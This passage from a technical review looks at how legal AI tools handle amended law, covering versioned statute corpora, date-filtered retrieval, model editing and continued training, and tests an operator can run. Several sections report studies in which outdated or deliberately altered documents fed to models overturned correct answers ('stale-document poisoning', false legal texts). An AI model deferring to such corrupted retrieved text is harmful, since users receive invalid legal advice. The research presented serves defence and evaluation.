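| Switzerland | Current and earlier versions of federal law, which the publication statute requires in machine-readable form | The government can make exceptions |
| United Kingdom | Versions of an act or section at dated points in time | No version history before February 1991, or before 2006 for Northern Ireland |
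| Canada | Dated versions of federal acts and regulations | Acts from January 2003, regulations from March 2006 |
| New Zealand | Acts as they stood on specific dates | The search covers records, and the texts are separate files |
| Germany | Current federal law free of charge | Past and future versions need a subscription |

Cymbler and colleagues also list Gesetze im Internet, Germany's free official site, which appears to be a mistake. According to the Publications Office of the EU's *European Forum of Official Gazettes*, the site contains only law currently in force, and past and future versions are in juris, a paid service. A free government portal with past and future versions has been in a pilot phase since 2025, and DigitalService's *New Legal Information Portal* gives 2028 as the planned completion date.

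### Current text or every version?

An operator whose users ask only about today's rules may not need old versions. A corpus of current law is smaller, cheaper and often free, but somebody has to update it promptly. The German site normally incorporates changes within two to five days, according to the Publications Office of the EU. An operator could cover that gap by adding a short notice to the prompt about any important change that is about to take effect.

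Questions often concern past events, which makes it harder to retrieve the right law. A tenant may ask in 2026 whether an email sent in December 2024 was valid. A simple safeguard is to store the date on which each provision's current wording took effect. Section 574b has had its present wording since 1 January 2025, so software can detect that the email is older and warn the user that an earlier version may apply. This doesn't require the earlier text, but the software must use the date of the section's latest amendment rather than the statute's date.

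| What users ask about | What the corpus needs |
|---|---|
| Rules that apply today | Current text, prompt updates and the start date of each provision |
| Past events, old contracts, tax returns | Every version back to the earliest likely event |
| Planning for next year | Enacted versions that are not yet in force |
| What a reform changed | Old and new versions, with a separate search for each date |

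Future versions of a law are useful for planning, but a search without a working date filter could present one as current law. The French corpus, for example, includes provisions that take effect as late as 2031. An operator who cannot filter reliably by date is safer with current text alone, because a versioned corpus contains far more texts that don't apply on a given date.

### Testing the search on its own

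It is worth testing the search separately from the model, by checking which version it returns instead of whether the final answer is right. De Martim proposes criteria for this, based on legal theory and not on experiments. They translate into five requests:

- the text on the last day of one version and on the first day of the next, such as article 219 on 31 December 2018 and 1 January 2019;
- the text on a date before the provision existed, where the right result is that there was none;
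- today's text of a provision that lawmakers have already amended with effect from a later date;
- the act that introduced a given version and the act that ended it;
- a provision whose wording has stayed the same while the courts have changed its meaning.

Many statute collections will fail the last request. De Martim's example is Brazil's constitutional presumption of innocence, whose wording has not changed since 1988. In 1991 the courts held that it allowed imprisonment after a first appeal had failed. They reversed this in 2009, returned to it in 2016 and reversed it again in 2019. A date filter returns the same text for all four periods, so the corpus also needs the court decisions, each with the dates when its reading prevailed.

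## When the retrieved text is outdated, incomplete or contradicts the model

A retrieval system can return the wrong text even if it filters by date. The corpus may lack the latest amendment, a record may have the wrong end date, or the search may find a statute but miss the judgment that changed its meaning. The effect on the answer depends on how the model combines the text with what it learned in training. There are four cases to distinguish:

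- The text is current, but the model learned the old rule.
- The text has lapsed, but the model learned the new rule.
- The text is the right version of a statute, but the case law that interprets it is missing.
- The search returns several versions of the same rule.

### Current text, outdated memory

Operators add retrieval mainly to correct outdated memory, and it usually works. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger gave six models current guidance on 87 medical questions (*Stale-Document Poisoning*, 2026). Four answered all 87 correctly, and the other two missed one each. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that four of five models followed a single supplied source at least 94% of the time.

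In an example from *Legal-R1* (2026), a model was asked for Article 14 of China's consumer protection law. Without retrieval, it recited an older version, which lacks the clause on protecting personal information. With retrieval, it reproduced the current article.

The medical texts were one line long, and the Chinese task only required reproducing an article. Long judgments are harder to use correctly. Lexis+ AI, for example, cited *Lopez* as support for a rule that the case had overruled.

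### Outdated text, current memory

A model that readily follows current text may follow outdated text just as readily. Ahmed and colleagues call it "stale-document poisoning" when a model answers correctly on its own but incorrectly after reading an outdated document.

The researchers collected 317 rules and recommendations that had been reversed: 100 in law, 87 in medicine, 70 in the policies of online platforms and 60 in software. For each one, they wrote a question and two one-line documents, one with the current answer and one with the old answer, based on official sources that carried a date. Each model first answered the questions without a document. The researchers then repeated the questions it got right, this time with the outdated document. The poisoning rate is the share of these correct answers that the model then abandoned.

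| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

Being larger or knowing more did not reliably stop a model from abandoning correct answers. Llama 70B abandoned more of its correct legal answers than Llama 8B did. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions in every field correctly without retrieved text, but when given an outdated document, it abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers and 12 of its 46 correct legal answers.

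The rates in the table come from a harsh prompt that labeled the outdated line the "most current" documentation and told the model to follow it over prior knowledge. A model that gave the old answer was therefore following the operator's instructions. Without the label and the instruction, the medical rate fell to 37% for Qwen 7B and 30% for Llama 8B. Removing the instruction accounted for nearly all of the drop.

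The prompt mattered less in law. When the prompt had neither the label nor the instruction, the outdated line still overturned 44% of Qwen 7B's correct answers and 17% of Llama 8B's.

Operators of legal tools have good reason to tell a model to rely on the retrieved documents, since this discourages it from inventing law. The results suggest that this instruction also makes a lapsed document more harmful. But removing it might make the model less likely to follow current text, and Ahmed and colleagues tested current text only with the instruction in place. Operators should therefore test their products with and without the instruction.

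A model may also follow a document that it has labelled as outdated. Llama 8B classified all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but in a separate prompt it still gave the old recommendation on 32 of 53 questions that it had answered correctly on its own. However, it also classified 39 of the 87 current documents as superseded, so its labels are weak evidence that it recognised which documents were outdated. The second prompt also told it to follow the document.

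### Telling the model when a text stopped applying

The researchers also tested whether dates help a model judge an old text. They chose 50 reversals with a known end date and showed each model every old text twice, once with a question dated before the text lapsed and once with a question dated after. The model had to choose between the old answer and the new one.

Each score below is the share of old answers for questions dated while the text was valid, minus the share for questions dated after it lapsed. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the question date made no difference.

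| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a small table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The low scores with dates alone are partly unavoidable. A document's date doesn't show when its advice lapsed, and a model that hasn't learned of the change can't infer that date. The other columns are more useful to an operator, because a versioned corpus already contains the end dates. Adding "valid until 31 December 2024" to the old section 574b takes only five words. The two large models almost always used such information correctly, but the small models often did not.

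### Attempts to keep outdated text out

Ahmed and colleagues also tried to stop outdated documents from reaching the model. Their search index held one current and two outdated documents for each question, and software ranked the results with this formula:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text mentions that it replaces an earlier one

With correct dates, the ranking lowered the poisoning rate on legal questions from 64% to 54% for Qwen 7B and from 70% to 61% for GPT-4o. The rates on medical questions fell by 5 and 9 percentage points. Without dates, the results ranged from 4 points better to 1 point worse. With wrong dates, the software never selected the current document.

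The team also tried editing Qwen 7B's internal activity to push it towards the current answer. This corrected at most 2 of 14 medical answers and 1 of 14 legal ones, no better than random edits of the same size.

### Legal texts with false details

Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, tested how models respond when an official-looking text is wrong, and whether law is more vulnerable than medicine. They compared models on four axes:

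- *knowledge recall*, answering from memory;
- *knowledge grounding*, answering with correct reference texts;
- *knowledge confidence*, answering with texts altered to mislead;
- *format perturbation*, answering the same questions in a different format.

The law test has 1,127 generated multiple-choice questions about pairs of EU acts in which one act repeals, corrects, extends or otherwise affects the other. The medicine test is MedQA, a set of exam questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

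| Model | Law, from memory | Law, correct texts | Law, altered texts | Medicine, altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 44 | 80 | 18 | 11 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 86 | 20 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47 | 68 | 32 | 12 |
| Mistral 3 14B | 53 | 87 | 20 | 13 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 54 | 88 | 14 | 52 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 63 | 93 | 13 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71 | 98 | 14 | 19 |

Guessing would score 25%, so the altered texts led most models to wrong answers rather than just making them guess. When only a fifth of the passages were false, GPT-OSS 20B scored 36%, compared with 88% on correct texts.

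Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models defer more to false authority in law than in medicine, and that larger models are worse. Their figures support both claims only weakly. With altered texts, four of the seven models did worse in medicine than in law. The two GPT-OSS models scored almost the same in law, and the larger Qwen model did slightly better than the smaller one.

Correct texts helped far more in law, where they raised Gemini's score by 27 percentage points, than in medicine, where they raised it by 3. But the legal texts were the acts that the questions came from, while the medical texts were generated background passages, and Gemini already answered 87% of the medical questions correctly without any text.

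A language model had created the altered texts by changing dates, scope and the relations between acts, or by adding distracting details, so they were not real superseded laws. The prompt allowed the tested models to disregard misleading text, but nothing marked the changes as false, and a lawyer who trusted the documents might have made the same mistakes. The results are therefore good evidence that a model won't detect a corrupted corpus, but weaker evidence about whether it can recognise a repealed act.

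When given the correct texts, Gemini correctly answered 99% of the questions where one act expressly repealed the other, compared with 89% for GPT-OSS 120B and 62% for Llama 8B. A capable model can usually work out the effect of a repeal if it receives both acts, which is a reason to include the repealing act in the corpus.

The format tests mainly give operators reason to be wary of multiple-choice questions. Models often scored higher on legal questions when given the answer options without the question than when the researchers replaced the correct option with "none of the provided options is correct". Some of the models' success evidently came from patterns in the options, so an operator should ask for written answers.

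### The right statute without the case law

A correct, current statute can still lead to a wrong answer if the courts have changed how it applies, as they did with Brazil's presumption of innocence.

Measuring the effect of leaving out the case law requires three conditions: no text, the statute alone, and the statute with the case. In *Reasoning Over Recall*, Kannan tested only the first two, so the experiment can't show how much withholding the case mattered. Its hearsay questions are also a problem, because they come from *LegalBench* (2023) and ask only whether a statement meets the definition of hearsay, which the withheld Supreme Court case doesn't decide.

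Better evidence shows that supplying statutes alone does little to improve a model's full legal analysis. In *GPBam*, Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) had models write complete legal opinions on 81 practice cases for the German state examination in public law. Model solutions to these cases average about 7,000 words and cite 52 different provisions. Supplying 91% of those provisions raised the scores of seven models by only 2 to 6 points out of 100.

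The study doesn't separate the effects of missing case law from those of weak reasoning or poor writing. But Zubaer and colleagues cite work on German employment contracts in which condensed examination guidelines helped models more than full-text sources did. Such guidelines presumably explain how courts read a provision, so a short summary of the leading decisions may be more useful than a longer extract from the statute.

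A retrieved provision can be incomplete even when no case law is involved, because it often depends on definitions or exceptions in other provisions. Chae, Yeom and colleagues report in *Evaluating Structure-Aware Retrieval and Safety in Statute-Centric Legal QA* that models often invent content when they receive only part of the relevant fire-safety rules. An operator can reduce the risk by linking each provision to the others it refers to and to the decisions that interpret it, so that the software retrieves them together.

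### Several versions at once

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *HoH* that retrieving an outdated version of a text does considerable harm even when the new version is retrieved with it. They built questions from facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. The prompt gave today's date and the date of each passage, and told the model to prefer the newest information.

| Passages supplied | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
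|---|---|---|---|
| Current passage and two irrelevant ones | 93% | 89% | 77% |
| Current passage, then outdated one | 90% | 71% | 42% |
| Outdated passage, then current one | 75% | 64% | 70% |

The percentages are the share of answers that were correct. The order of the passages mattered a great deal. The Llama models did better with the current passage first and Qwen did better with it last, so an operator who finds a good order for one model may have to change it for the next. These are small or older models, and stronger ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

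The old version may be especially harmful when it agrees with the model's memory. *Task Matters* (2025) describes earlier work in which models stuck to a wrong answer more often if that answer appeared anywhere in the supplied text. For an ordinary question with a known governing date, supplying only the version in force on that date is safest.

### Why the newest text may not be the valid one

Ranking newer documents higher, a common shortcut, can put repealed rules above current law. For example, a web page from last week that repeats a repealed rule could rank above a section of law that was last amended in 1990 but is still in force.

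The formula that Ahmed and colleagues used makes this easy to see. Suppose the candidates date from 2024 to 2026, so that recency runs from 0 for 2024 to 1 for 2026. The current section 574b, from 2025, has a similarity of 0.8 to the tenant's question. A 2026 blog post that still requires a signature has a similarity of 0.7. The statute scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65 and the blog post scores 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.85, so the outdated post ranks first. (The similarities are invented.)

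Some systems have a language model rank the search results, and a date can influence the model even if nobody has told it to prefer new documents. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, had seven models rank 100 web passages for each query. They then added a false publication date to each passage, changed nothing else, and had the models rank the passages again. They dated the last-ranked passage 2025 and went back one year for each place higher, so the top passage was dated 1926.

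After this change, the average date of the top ten passages moved forward by 0.8 to 4.8 years, depending on the model and the set of queries. One passage moved 95 places. In a second test, four models chose between two passages that human assessors had rated equally relevant. When the researchers dated the preferred passage 1980 and the other 2025, the models changed their choice 9% to 25% of the time.

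The study's design probably exaggerates the effect. It always gave the newest dates to the lowest-ranked passages, so any reshuffling would have made the top of the list look newer. A move of 95 places is harder to explain that way. The models are also old, and the passages were not legal texts. Still, website owners often update a page's date after correcting a typo, so even a modest preference for new dates could rank a recently dated page about an old statute above the current one.

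Favouring recent pages can also hide correct ones. When Ouyang and colleagues set their search engine to favour newer pages, the share of searches with an outdated page in the top five results fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with a current page also fell, from 87% to 70%. Prior and colleagues conclude that software should treat validity as a hard constraint, as a date filter does. Recency can then help to rank commentary, which has no validity dates to filter by.

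### Three checks an operator can run

An operator can test how a product handles bad retrieval by changing the texts it retrieves. As in any test on amended law, the old and new versions must give different answers to each question. Otherwise, the operator can't tell from an unchanged answer whether the product ignored the change.

The operator should first ask each question without any documents, to see which rule the model has learned. The three checks are then:

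1. **Swap in the old version.** Replace the current text with the lapsed one, keep its validity dates and ask about an event after it lapsed. For section 574b, this could be the tenant's email of 20 February 2025.
2. **Remove the dates.** Supply the old and new versions together, first with their validity dates and then without them.
3. **Require the version and its dates.** Have every answer state which version it applies and when that version was valid, and have software compare this with the corpus and the governing date.

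| Check | Result | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | The answer applies the old rule without comment | The model will not catch a lapsed text, so software has to reject it before the model sees it |
| Old version | The answer points out that the text has lapsed | The model noticed the problem in this case, but the date filter is still necessary |
| Old version | The answer gives the new rule and ignores the text | The model probably answered from memory, and may also ignore a correct text after the next amendment |
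| No dates | A correct answer becomes wrong | The model was relying on the dates, so a missing or false date in the corpus can cause errors |
| No dates | The answer stays correct | Memory or the order of the texts may explain it; reverse the order and try an amendment from after the training cutoff |
| No dates | The answer is wrong both times | Dates don't help this model choose, so give it only one version |
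| Stated version | The dates match the corpus and cover the governing date | The answer names the right version, but may still misapply it |
| Stated version | The dates match the corpus but don't cover the governing date | The answer relies on the wrong version; software should block it |
| Stated version | The dates match nothing in the corpus | The model invented or misread them; software should block the answer |

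*STALE* (2026), a test of whether AI assistants notice that stored information is out of date, found that models often recognise this when asked directly but go along with a question that assumes the old information. The operator should therefore test both kinds of question, by asking whether an email is enough to object and also how to sign the letter of objection. A good answer to the second question would explain that a signed letter is no longer necessary.

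The first two checks belong with the operator's other tests on amended law. The third check can run on every live answer, since software only has to compare dates. It misses answers that state the right dates but apply the old rule from memory, so someone has to compare a sample of answers with the retrieved text.

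## Changing the model's weights to take in new law

Retrieval supplies the current text for each question but doesn't change what the model learned about the old law. Developers can try to correct that by changing the weights. From smallest to largest, the options are to edit what the model learned about a single provision, fine-tune it on a set of new provisions, add separately trained modules, continue the original training on recent text, or replace the model. Every option except replacing the model requires access to the weights or a developer that offers training as a service, so many companies that rent a commercial model can't use them.

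### Editing one provision

An editing method looks for the weights that produce a particular fact and changes only those. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), one of the best-known methods, treats one layer of the model as a lookup table. The layer multiplies a vector k, which represents the subject of the fact, by a weight matrix W. ROME computes the output v that would lead the model to the new answer, and replaces W with

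W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ, where uᵀk = 1.

The layer now returns v for the edited subject. For any other input x, the layer's output changes by (v − Wk)(uᵀx), so the method chooses u to keep uᵀx small for unrelated subjects.

A good edit has to change the answers that depend on the new fact and leave others alone. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of teaching a model that Rishi Sunak is the British prime minister. This should change the model's answer about who is married to the prime minister without changing its answer about Sunak's date of birth. The paper also finds that editing methods mostly memorise the new fact.

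Statutes make this harder because they are long. In CounterFact, a standard editing test, the new answer averages fewer than seven characters, while an article of China's Criminal Law has about 136 Chinese characters. *LeKUBE* (Wang, Su et al., 2024) fits statutes into the usual format by storing each article as a triplet of its name, the words "content is", and its full text.

An edit based on such a triplet can leave answers to related questions unchanged. For section 574b of the German Civil Code, the edit makes the new wording, *in Textform*, the likely continuation when a prompt names the section and asks for its content. But a tenant who asks "Can I object to my landlord's notice by email?" doesn't name the section. The model can answer from other things it learned that the edit didn't target, such as template letters with a signature line or advice columns warning that an email doesn't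 count. The same model could therefore recite the new section correctly and still tell the tenant that the email is void.

*AUTOLAW* (2025) instead represents each legal edit as a scenario and its expected answer. This trains the model on the conclusion directly, but somebody has to write the scenarios and mark where the change stops applying. For example, a landlord's notice to terminate the same tenancy still needs a handwritten signature.

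### Reciting a new article and applying it

To measure the gap between reciting and applying, Wang and colleagues had law students invent amendments to 180 articles of China's Criminal Law and Civil Code. The students changed the legal consequences, the elements of an offence or claim, or the conduct that an article covers. The benchmark has five tests:

1. **Accuracy.** The model recites the new article word for word, and names the article when given its text.
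2. **Generality.** It judges statements about what changed, and answers a multiple-choice question about a case in which the amendment changes the result.
3. **Locality.** It answers questions about 60 articles that nobody changed.
4. **Scalability.** The researchers compare updating each of nine chapters in a separate copy of the model with updating all nine in one copy.
5. **Retainability.** They update the criminal law, then the Civil Code, and check whether the model still answers the criminal-law questions as well as before.

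The researchers compared three editing methods with two kinds of fine-tuning. ROME and Knowledge Neurons change selected weights. Self-Edit has the model write questions and answers about each new article, then trains the model on them. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, while LoRA leaves them frozen and trains small added matrices. The table shows two of the four models.

| Method | Baichuan2 13B recites | Baichuan2 13B applies | LegalAID 7B recites | LegalAID 7B applies |
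|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 1% | 42% | 1% | 37% |
| ROME | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Knowledge Neurons | 1% | 42% | 1% | 37% |
| LoRA | 1% | 42% | 2% | 35% |
| Full fine-tuning | 77% | 44% | 94% | 40% |
| Self-Edit | 100% | 47% | 70% | 38% |
| Keyword search | 7% | 45% | 17% | 35% |
| Right article in the prompt | 32% | 64% | 51% | 44% |

After Self-Edit, Baichuan2 recited every new article but correctly applied only eight more of the 180 than before. With the right article in the prompt, it correctly applied 40 more. A third model, ChatGLM3, recited 93% of the articles after full fine-tuning but did slightly worse on the cases. The fourth, ChatLaw, got every case wrong after the same training.

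Learning to recite an article from its number also did not teach the models to name the article from its text. Baichuan2 named the right article for 51% of the texts before full fine-tuning and 41% afterwards. After Self-Edit, only 2% of its answers to these questions named any article, so the training had damaged its ability to follow the instruction.

ROME broke down as the edits accumulated. Baichuan2 answered 36% of the case questions correctly when the researchers edited each chapter in a separate copy, and none when they put all the edits into one copy. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) found similar but uneven damage outside law. Llama 3 8B scored 63% on a test outside the edited material after one physics edit and 25% after 100, but 100 history edits caused no such drop.

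Knowledge Neurons preserved unchanged law better than the other weight-changing methods, but its scores suggest that it hardly changed anything. The test may have been unfair to LoRA, because LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning and Wang and colleagues used the same rate for both.

The poor search results are only weak evidence against retrieval. The search covered old and new versions of every law without a filter, and even the keyword search found the right text for only about half of the recitation requests. All four models are also small and old, and LegalAID gained little even when given the right article. A stronger model might draw more conclusions from a text it has learned.

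The updates took little computing time. Updating Baichuan2 with all 180 articles took 15 minutes with LoRA and 30 minutes with full fine-tuning on two GPUs, almost three hours with Self-Edit, and 57 minutes with ROME on four GPUs. Preparing correct training examples and testing the result would probably take an operator far longer.

There is little newer evidence on how well editing works for law. *LexTempus* (T.Y.S.S and Vuong, 2025) argues that editing suits separate facts better than gradual shifts in how courts read a rule, because it requires first identifying exactly which knowledge is out of date.

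### Training in date order

Developers usually shuffle the documents they use for fine-tuning, so a judgment from 1980 may follow one from 2015. *ChronosLex* (T.Y.S.S, Vuong and Grabmair, 2024) instead trained models on one period after another, starting each round from the weights produced by the previous one. The models assigned topics to UK and EU legislation and predicted which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a case involved.

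The researchers first confirmed that, in all six datasets, models trained on the newer half of the documents did better on later documents than models trained on the older half, which had the same number of documents. Training on both halves did better still.

The scores below are macro-F1, which accounts for both missed and false labels and weights rare and common labels equally. The last column shows scores after adding *replay*, which mixes stored older documents into each new round of training.

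| Dataset | Shuffled | Date order | Date order with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK legislation, 18 topics | 75.0 | 78.7 | 80.3 |
| UK legislation, 69 topics | 54.9 | 55.2 | 55.9 |
| EU legislation, 21 topics | 67.7 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| EU legislation, 127 topics | 44.2 | 45.0 | 45.4 |
| Human rights, violations found | 53.3 | 52.4 | 55.9 |
| Human rights, violations alleged | 51.9 | 50.8 | 49.3 |

Date order alone helped on three datasets and hurt on three. The researchers attribute the harm to overfitting to the most recent period. Some of the differences are too small to mean much. On the UK data with 69 topics, the standard deviation was about 12 points.

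Another way to protect older knowledge is elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + λ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i before the update, Fᵢ estimates how much earlier tasks depended on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty therefore makes important weights move less.

In a second test, T.Y.S.S and colleagues repeatedly trained models on past data and tested them on the next period. All five methods of protecting older knowledge beat ordinary training on nearly every measure. The researchers write that the methods won on every measure, but for alleged human rights violations, three had slightly lower macro-F1 than shuffled training.

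These results are about sorting documents, and a model can correctly label a statute "housing" without knowing which version is in force. They are better evidence for keeping old documents in the training data than for any method of teaching a model about amendments.

### Adding a module when the law shifts

LexTempus leaves the original model's weights unchanged and trains small added modules, called experts, on court judgments in date order. T.Y.S.S and Vuong used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, partly because it had been trained on little legal text and so was unlikely to have memorised the test material. They used 15,729 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and 29,856 of the EU's Court of Justice, running from the 1950s and 1960s to 2022.

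The system starts with one expert. Before training on each judgment, the software measures its perplexity, which is high when the model predicts a text badly. If the value stands out from those of the previous 100 documents, the software takes this as a sign of a shift, freezes the current expert and adds a new one that starts as a copy. (The published thresholds for this step are negative, which doesn't fit the description, so a team that copies the method will have to find its own setting.)

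To handle a new text, the software compares it with clusters of the documents that trained each expert. If dᵢ is the distance from the text to expert i's nearest cluster, that expert's weight is

wᵢ = (1/dᵢ) / Σ(1/dⱼ).

If two experts are at distances of 2 and 6, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The software averages the experts' parameters using these weights and uses the result as a single module.

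This routing doesn't use the governing date. Two questions about section 574b, one on an email from December 2024 and one on an email from February 2025, have almost identical wording, so they would get almost the same mixture of experts. Similarity search has the same weakness when choosing between versions of a statute.

The table compares LexTempus with other ways of training on the same judgments. Lower perplexity is better. The last column gives a score out of 100 for how well generated paragraphs agreed with the real ones in 750 later human rights judgments.

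| Method | Perplexity, human rights | Perplexity, EU | Agreement with real text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.22 | 5.28 | 41.5 |
| One added module | 2.53 | 4.72 | 59.2 |
| LexTempus | 2.46 | 4.65 | 65.3 |
| Replay favouring recent judgments | 2.45 | 4.63 | 69.5 |

Replay did slightly better throughout, but it updates every weight and needs 30% more training data. LexTempus updates 0.8% as many weights and takes 12% longer to answer.

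T.Y.S.S and Vuong also report two cases in which replay led the model to rely on older precedent. In a case about a transgender applicant in Lithuania, the replay model relied on a 1990 judgment that let states refuse to recognise a change of gender, while LexTempus cited the 2002 judgment that had overturned this position. In a hate speech case, the replay model cited a 2015 judgment and LexTempus cited a 2020 decision.

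Two hand-picked examples can't show that replay generally makes a model more outdated. The Lithuanian case dates from 2007, so it may have been in the models' training data. The 2020 decision also did not overrule the 2015 judgment. The risk is still plausible because replay repeats old documents and the method doesn't mark which ones later courts rejected.

### Continuing the training on recent text

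Continued pretraining trains the model to predict the next token, as in its original training, but on newer documents. These can include the amended statutes as well as judgments and commentary that apply them, which are missing when a model is trained only to recite a statutory article.

Continued training also takes far more data. *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)* (2026) describes a Chinese legal model whose developers continued training on 200 GB of text. Only 20% of this was legal text, and the rest was general text to preserve the model's other abilities. *Mecellem Models* (2026), on Turkish law, combines a gradual move from general to legal text, replay of earlier documents, and a low learning rate to guard against forgetting.

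Forgetting may be a smaller problem than researchers once thought. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports that when six models were trained further on data from after their cutoffs, loss of general abilities was not the main way the training failed. Earlier studies usually assumed that new data had nothing in common with the old, but new web crawls overlap with it considerably.

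For law, that overlap helps preserve what the model knew, including rules that no longer apply. Cheng and colleagues found that new crawls still contain many old pages, so a developer who only adds recent web data may strengthen the old rule along with the new one. Removing outdated pages, or labelling them with the period they describe, might help, but the general studies of forgetting don't test this.

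### Making a model use the newest answer it knows

Sometimes the model has already learned the new rule but answers with the old one. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, tried to correct this by training the model without teaching it new facts. They collected 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2 70B's answers best matched those for 2019, though its training data ran to September 2022.

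The researchers trained the model on 5,000 questions that it already had some chance of answering correctly for 2022. They paired each question with its 2022 answer and left the date out of the question, so the model had to learn a general preference for that year. The scores below measure the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Llama 2 70B | Match with 2022 answers | Match with 2021 answers | Best match with any year |
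|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 17.2 | 19.8 | 55.9 |
| Prompt with "as of 2022" and five examples | 27.4 | 23.9 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned to 2022 | 27.9 | 23.7 | 55.4 |
| Fine-tuned to 2021 | 20.8 | 29.2 | 56.7 |

The last column is the best evidence that training changed which answer the model chose and added little knowledge. The model's best match with any year hardly changed, though it should have risen if the model had learned many new facts. The test questions also came from different Wikipedia pages than the training questions, and the model did not improve more on test questions that resembled the training questions.

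The prompt did almost as well as the training, so an operator should try it first. Training mainly saves adding the year and examples to every question. (Van Adrichem and colleagues had less success when they tried to shift a model's current year.)

In law, this kind of tuning could help only a model that has already learned the new rule, as with putting a date in the prompt. Tuning towards the latest year could also cause newer-law errors, since the version tuned to 2022 matched the 2021 answers less well than the version tuned to 2021.

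Zhao and colleagues tested a variant that trains the model to give the most recent answer it knows, stating that answer's year first. It scored a little lower for 2022, at 25.7, but it is more useful for law because a user who reads that an answer dates from 2019 has a reason to check it.

### Testing a revised statute before courts apply it

After any of these updates, the operator needs to know whether the model applies the new law, often before a court has decided a case under it. To test this, *LawShift* divides a criminal provision into six parts: who acts, what they do, to whom or what, under what outward conditions, with what state of mind, and what the sentence is. Its 31 types of revision widen or narrow the provision's scope, add or remove a condition, or change the sentence.

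Its developers use *metamorphic testing*, which checks how an answer should change when the input changes and doesn't need a court judgment to supply the correct answer. For example, if a provision on theft from homes is extended to cars, the prediction for a theft from a parked car should change, while the prediction for a burglary should stay the same. For each type of revision, the dataset contains the law before and after the change, with cases for both versions.

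The five models tested were reliable when the result should stay the same but did poorly when it should change. A system that ignored every amendment would show the same pattern, so only questions where the result should change test whether a model has adapted. Large language models adapted better than the other systems only when the sentence changed. All the models did worse on changes implied by the wording than on changes stated explicitly.

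The benchmark's developers suspect that the models match keywords without understanding the provision. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) instead describes the failure as a return to outdated concepts from the training data. More training on new law should help more if outdated concepts are the problem, since a model that only matches keywords may just learn new ones.

### Checking that old law survives

A model that has learned an amendment still needs the earlier version for earlier events. It can learn some old law from recent judgments, because courts continue to apply it. In *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026), performance fell by 27.9 percentage points when a model trained on pre-war decisions was tested on decisions from the full-scale war. The drop was smaller when a model trained on wartime decisions was tested on pre-war ones,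 because wartime courts apply many pre-war statutes alongside the new ones. But recent judgments are a better source for old statutes still in force than for the replaced wording of an amended section, which appears in fewer and fewer new judgments.

The operator should run the same questions before and after training, in four groups:

| Questions | What a drop in accuracy would mean |
|---|---|
| Events after the amendment | The training failed to teach the new rule |
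| Events before the amendment | The new rule has displaced the old one |
| Related rules that did not change | The update has spread too far |
| Other law and ordinary tasks | The training has damaged other abilities |

Cases under the old law and cases under the new law need separate scores. Suppose a test covers 100 amendments, with one case from before each amendment and one from after. The original model gets 90 of the earlier cases and 10 of the later ones right, and the updated model gets 60 and 95. The total rises from 100 to 155 out of 200, although the updated model fails 30 more of the earlier cases. The operator should keep the original weights so that it can go back to them.

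If the product uses retrieval, the test should also run with retrieval switched on. A model that has learned the new section 574b might ignore the old text when the retrieval software correctly supplies it for an email from December 2024.

### When an update is worth making

Retrieval is usually the better choice for a changed deadline, amount or form, because an operator can correct a document in minutes, check its dates and keep both the old and new versions. In LeKUBE, putting the right article of law in the prompt improved Baichuan2's performance more than any change to its weights.

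Training makes more sense when a reform introduces concepts that the model keeps misreading even when given the text, or when the product has to work without a document collection. It can also teach a skill that stays useful after the law is amended, as when Fan and colleagues trained a model to search by date. The product should still keep retrieval where possible, because the next amendment will make the new weights outdated too.

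Replacing the model is the most thorough update, and the developer pays for the training. The operator still has to repeat its tests and may have to rewrite its prompts. The new model also has a cutoff, only a later one, so it will become outdated too. Suppose each new model's data ends three months before its release, and a company switches on release day once a year. The newest data is three months old on the day of the switch and 15 months old just before the next one. Switching every six months would reduce the maximum age to nine months, but the minimum would still be three.

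A later cutoff also does not guarantee that the model has learned older reforms. John and colleagues, for example, found errors on India's 2018 contract reform.

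## Professional guidance, organisational policies and social conventions

Most of the methods for statutes depend on an official text and the date it took effect. Other rules often lack one or both, so it is harder to test a model on them and sometimes unclear what counts as an outdated answer.

| | Statutes | Professional guidance | Organisational policies | Social conventions |
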